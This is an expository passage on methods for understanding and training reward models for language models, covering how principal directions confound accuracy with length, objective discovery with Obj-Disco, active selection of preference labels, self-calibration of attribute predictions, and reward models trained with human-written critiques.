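The directions come without names. Suppose that a hidden state has only two entries, one for accuracy and one for length, and that four preferred answers exceed the rejected ones by (2, 1), (1, 2), (3, 4) and (4, 3). The differences vary most along the direction that adds the two entries together:

$$c = \frac{\text{accuracy} + \text{length}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

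This direction accounts for 80% of the variation. Someone who reads the pairs with the highest values of *c* will find that the preferred answers are more accurate, and may call the direction "accuracy". Another reader may notice that they are longer and call it "length". Both names fit the four pairs, but both can fail on new ones:

| Difference between two new answers | Value of *c* | Prediction from "accuracy" | Prediction from "length" |
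|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate by 1, shorter by 3 | −1.41 | Positive (wrong) | Negative (right) |
| More accurate by 3, shorter by 1 | 1.41 | Positive (right) | Negative (wrong) |

A developer needs a name for *c* to tell whether to raise or lower its weight. If the name is wrong, raising the weight to get more accurate answers may produce longer ones instead. The entries in a real hidden state have no labels either, so nobody could see the mixture by reading the formula for *c*. The analysis can't separate accuracy from length because the variation in the data doesn't show which combinations people regard as one quality. Requiring the directions to be at right angles doesn't help, since the qualities people care about may overlap.

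### Objectives that explain an existing reward

Another way to find dimensions is to start with a reward model and search for plain-language descriptions that reproduce its scores. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduces one such method, Obj-Disco. It requires a series of checkpoints from a policy's training run and the rewards for the answers each checkpoint generated.

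The search adds one objective at a time. It first finds prompts on which the current objectives predict the reward badly. A language model reads answers to these prompts from successive copies saved during training and proposes descriptions of how the answers change, such as "increase response length and verbosity". Another language model scores answers on each candidate description, and the search keeps the candidate that reduces the prediction error most. Several language models must also give similar scores when they use the description, and the average score must follow a smooth trend over training. The search then repeats with the part of the reward that is still unexplained.

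To test the result, Chen and colleagues trained a new policy on the discovered objectives alone. They scored both policies with the original reward model and divided the new policy's average reward by the original policy's. The ratio exceeded 90% in every setting. However, it depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which is arbitrary for most reward models. If the original policy averages 2 and the new one averages 1, the ratio is 50%. Adding 10 to every reward raises it to 92%. A more informative measure would be the new policy's improvement over the starting policy as a percentage of the original policy's improvement.

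Obj-Disco can find incentives that nobody thought to look for. Chen and colleagues applied it to a small reward model designed to promote helpfulness. In one run, the objectives it found included greater willingness to discuss illegal or unethical acts, with a weight of 0.08. It found at least one undesirable objective in 58.8% of 34 runs, compared with 44.1% for a method that chose from 15 objectives written by hand. A developer using Obj-Disco would still have missed the problem in about two out of five runs. A language model classified which objectives were undesirable.

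Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could connect the names with the behaviour. Participants saw examples that Obj-Disco had selected to illustrate an objective and chose its description from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The errors may come from the examples, the names or the similarity of the options. In any of these cases, a developer who reads a list of discovered objectives may misunderstand what the reward encourages.

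In a more encouraging test, participants saw an answer from the original policy and picked the most similar of four alternatives. They picked the answer from the policy trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the next best method. This is evidence that the objectives together reproduce some of the behaviour that the reward encourages. It isn't feature-level attribution, because it doesn't show which objective caused a particular answer's reward.

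The method does not require the signal to be a total reward. Someone could apply the same search to ArmoRM's correctness score and might find that "longer answers" or "more confident tone" predicts much of it. Editing answers to vary those properties would then show whether they change the score. Chen and colleagues did not try this, but it would apply the method to the scores that critics call opaque.

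### Choosing which labels to buy

When developers do pay for human labels, they can try to buy only the useful ones. Active concept labelling does this for reward models that work through named concepts, by selecting the labels that should improve the model most. Suppose such a model gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and safety a weight of 0.05, and its predictions for one answer are uncertain by 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. The helpfulness prediction adds 0.06 of uncertainty to the reward and the safety prediction adds 0.025, so a helpfulness label is more useful even though the safety prediction is less certain.

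Evidence for the savings comes mainly from plain preferences. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generate answers from 30 language models and estimate the reward of each one with a group of small networks. The networks' average is the estimate, and their disagreement gives the uncertainty. A selection rule then picks two answers per prompt for comparison. The following example shows how much the choice of rule matters:

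| Answer | Estimated reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.2 to 1.8 |

InfoMax, a standard rule, compares B with C because their order is the least certain. DeltaUCB, one of two new rules in the paper, compares A with C because that pair has the largest plausible gap (2.2 against −0.2). Melikidze and colleagues favour large gaps because earlier work suggested that clear contrasts are more useful for training than subtle ones. Their new rules matched or exceeded other ways of choosing pairs with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

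A language model made these comparisons, so the saving in human labour is a projection. People may also be better at judging some pairs than others. Pairs with large quality gaps may be a poor choice for attribute labels, because an excellent answer and a terrible one usually differ in correctness, helpfulness and coherence together, so comparing them does little to separate those qualities. A rule for attribute labels could select answers that are strong on one quality and weak on another, but Melikidze and colleagues select pairs only by overall quality.

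### Predicting a judge from 160 examples

A language model may already know most of what it needs to predict attribute ratings. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer a prompt and then predict how GPT-5.4 would score the answer on HelpSteer2's five attributes, from 0 to 9. Their measure of success is

$$\text{calibration} = \Big(1 - \frac{\text{mean absolute error}}{9}\Big)^{\gamma}$$

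where an exponent γ above 1 makes large errors count for more. With only a few examples in its prompt and no training, the model already scored between 0.50 and 0.70 on three benchmarks.

Training alternated between two phases. In the first, reinforcement learning rewarded good answers and accurate predictions. In the second, the model learned to copy GPT-5.4's actual scores for answers it had already written. Only the score tokens counted towards the loss in this phase, so that the answers would change as little as possible. Calibration rose on all three benchmarks, from 0.702 to 0.746, from 0.517 to 0.609 and from 0.504 to 0.609. The procedure used 160 different training examples, but GPT-5.4 had to score several answers to each prompt, so it made many more than 160 judgements.

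This is a cheap way to reproduce GPT-5.4's judgments. Zhang and colleagues also found that the gains persisted when other language models scored the answers, which suggests that their model learned more than GPT-5.4's particular scoring patterns. That result doesn't show agreement with people, since language models may share the same faults.

Calibrating a judge to human ratings is a separate task that may also need few labels. If people rate 200 answers for correctness, and the differences between their ratings and the judge's have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.06. That is precise enough to detect and subtract a general leniency of 0.3 points. If only 20 of the answers concern law, the standard error for legal answers is about 0.18, and the same leniency would be hard to tell from chance. A small sample can therefore correct a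 judge's overall level without revealing every subject on which the judge is wrong. The correction also carries over any halo effect in the human ratings.

### Learning from written critiques

People can explain a preference in words instead of rating attributes. Generative reward models also give explanations, writing a critique of two answers before naming the better one. Training usually rewards them only for the right choice, which a model can often make for a bad reason when there are only two options. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares critiques by several models with critiques that people wrote for HelpSteer3. It reports that the critique was flawed despite a correct choice in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised seven-billion-parameter reward model.

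They therefore gave a bonus for critiques that make the same main points as a person's. Another language model extracts the points from both and computes the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's points that the person also made with the share of the person's points that the model found. If the person makes two points and the model makes three, F1 is 0.4 when they have one point in common and 0.8 when they have two. The model earns the bonus when F1 exceeds 0.5 and it has chosen the right answer.

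Human critiques help here because language models are poor judges of critiques on their own. In a small check of 49 examples, GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound 49% of the time on its own, and 86% of the time when it compared main points with a human critique.

Most preference datasets contain no critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the bonus and applied it to pairs that had only a preference label. They kept updating this model during training because its predictions became less accurate as the critiques changed. The full training set had 164,000 pairs. The paper reports an average accuracy of 64.8% on seven benchmarks for the seven-billion-parameter version, but the seven published scores average 63.4%. Without the bonus for critiques, the average was 61.6%, so the gain is about two points rather than three. ArmoRM, which is two years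 older and slightly larger, averaged 65.7% on the same benchmarks. Wang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter version reached 73.0%.

The method still relies on human judgement, and may not need much less of it, because writing a useful critique requires careful reading. Its advantage is that annotators don't have to fit their reasons into a fixed list of attributes, so researchers can later use the same critiques to study qualities that nobody had listed.

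A critique gives neither a decomposition nor feature-level attribution, because it contains no numbers that add up to the reward and its reasons may not have influenced the choice, as the correct choices with flawed critiques suggest. But critiques are often specific enough to test. If a critique claims that an answer lost because it blamed the French Revolution on a weak king, someone can correct that sentence and run the comparison again. Wang and colleagues did part of this when they had Gemini 2.5 Pro revise answers using only the critiques. The revised programs passed 87.2% of the tests in a coding benchmark, compared with 82.3% when the critiques came from a model trained without the bonus. The better critiques evidently identified more real faults, but the researchers didn't check whether fixing those faults would have changed the reward model's choice.
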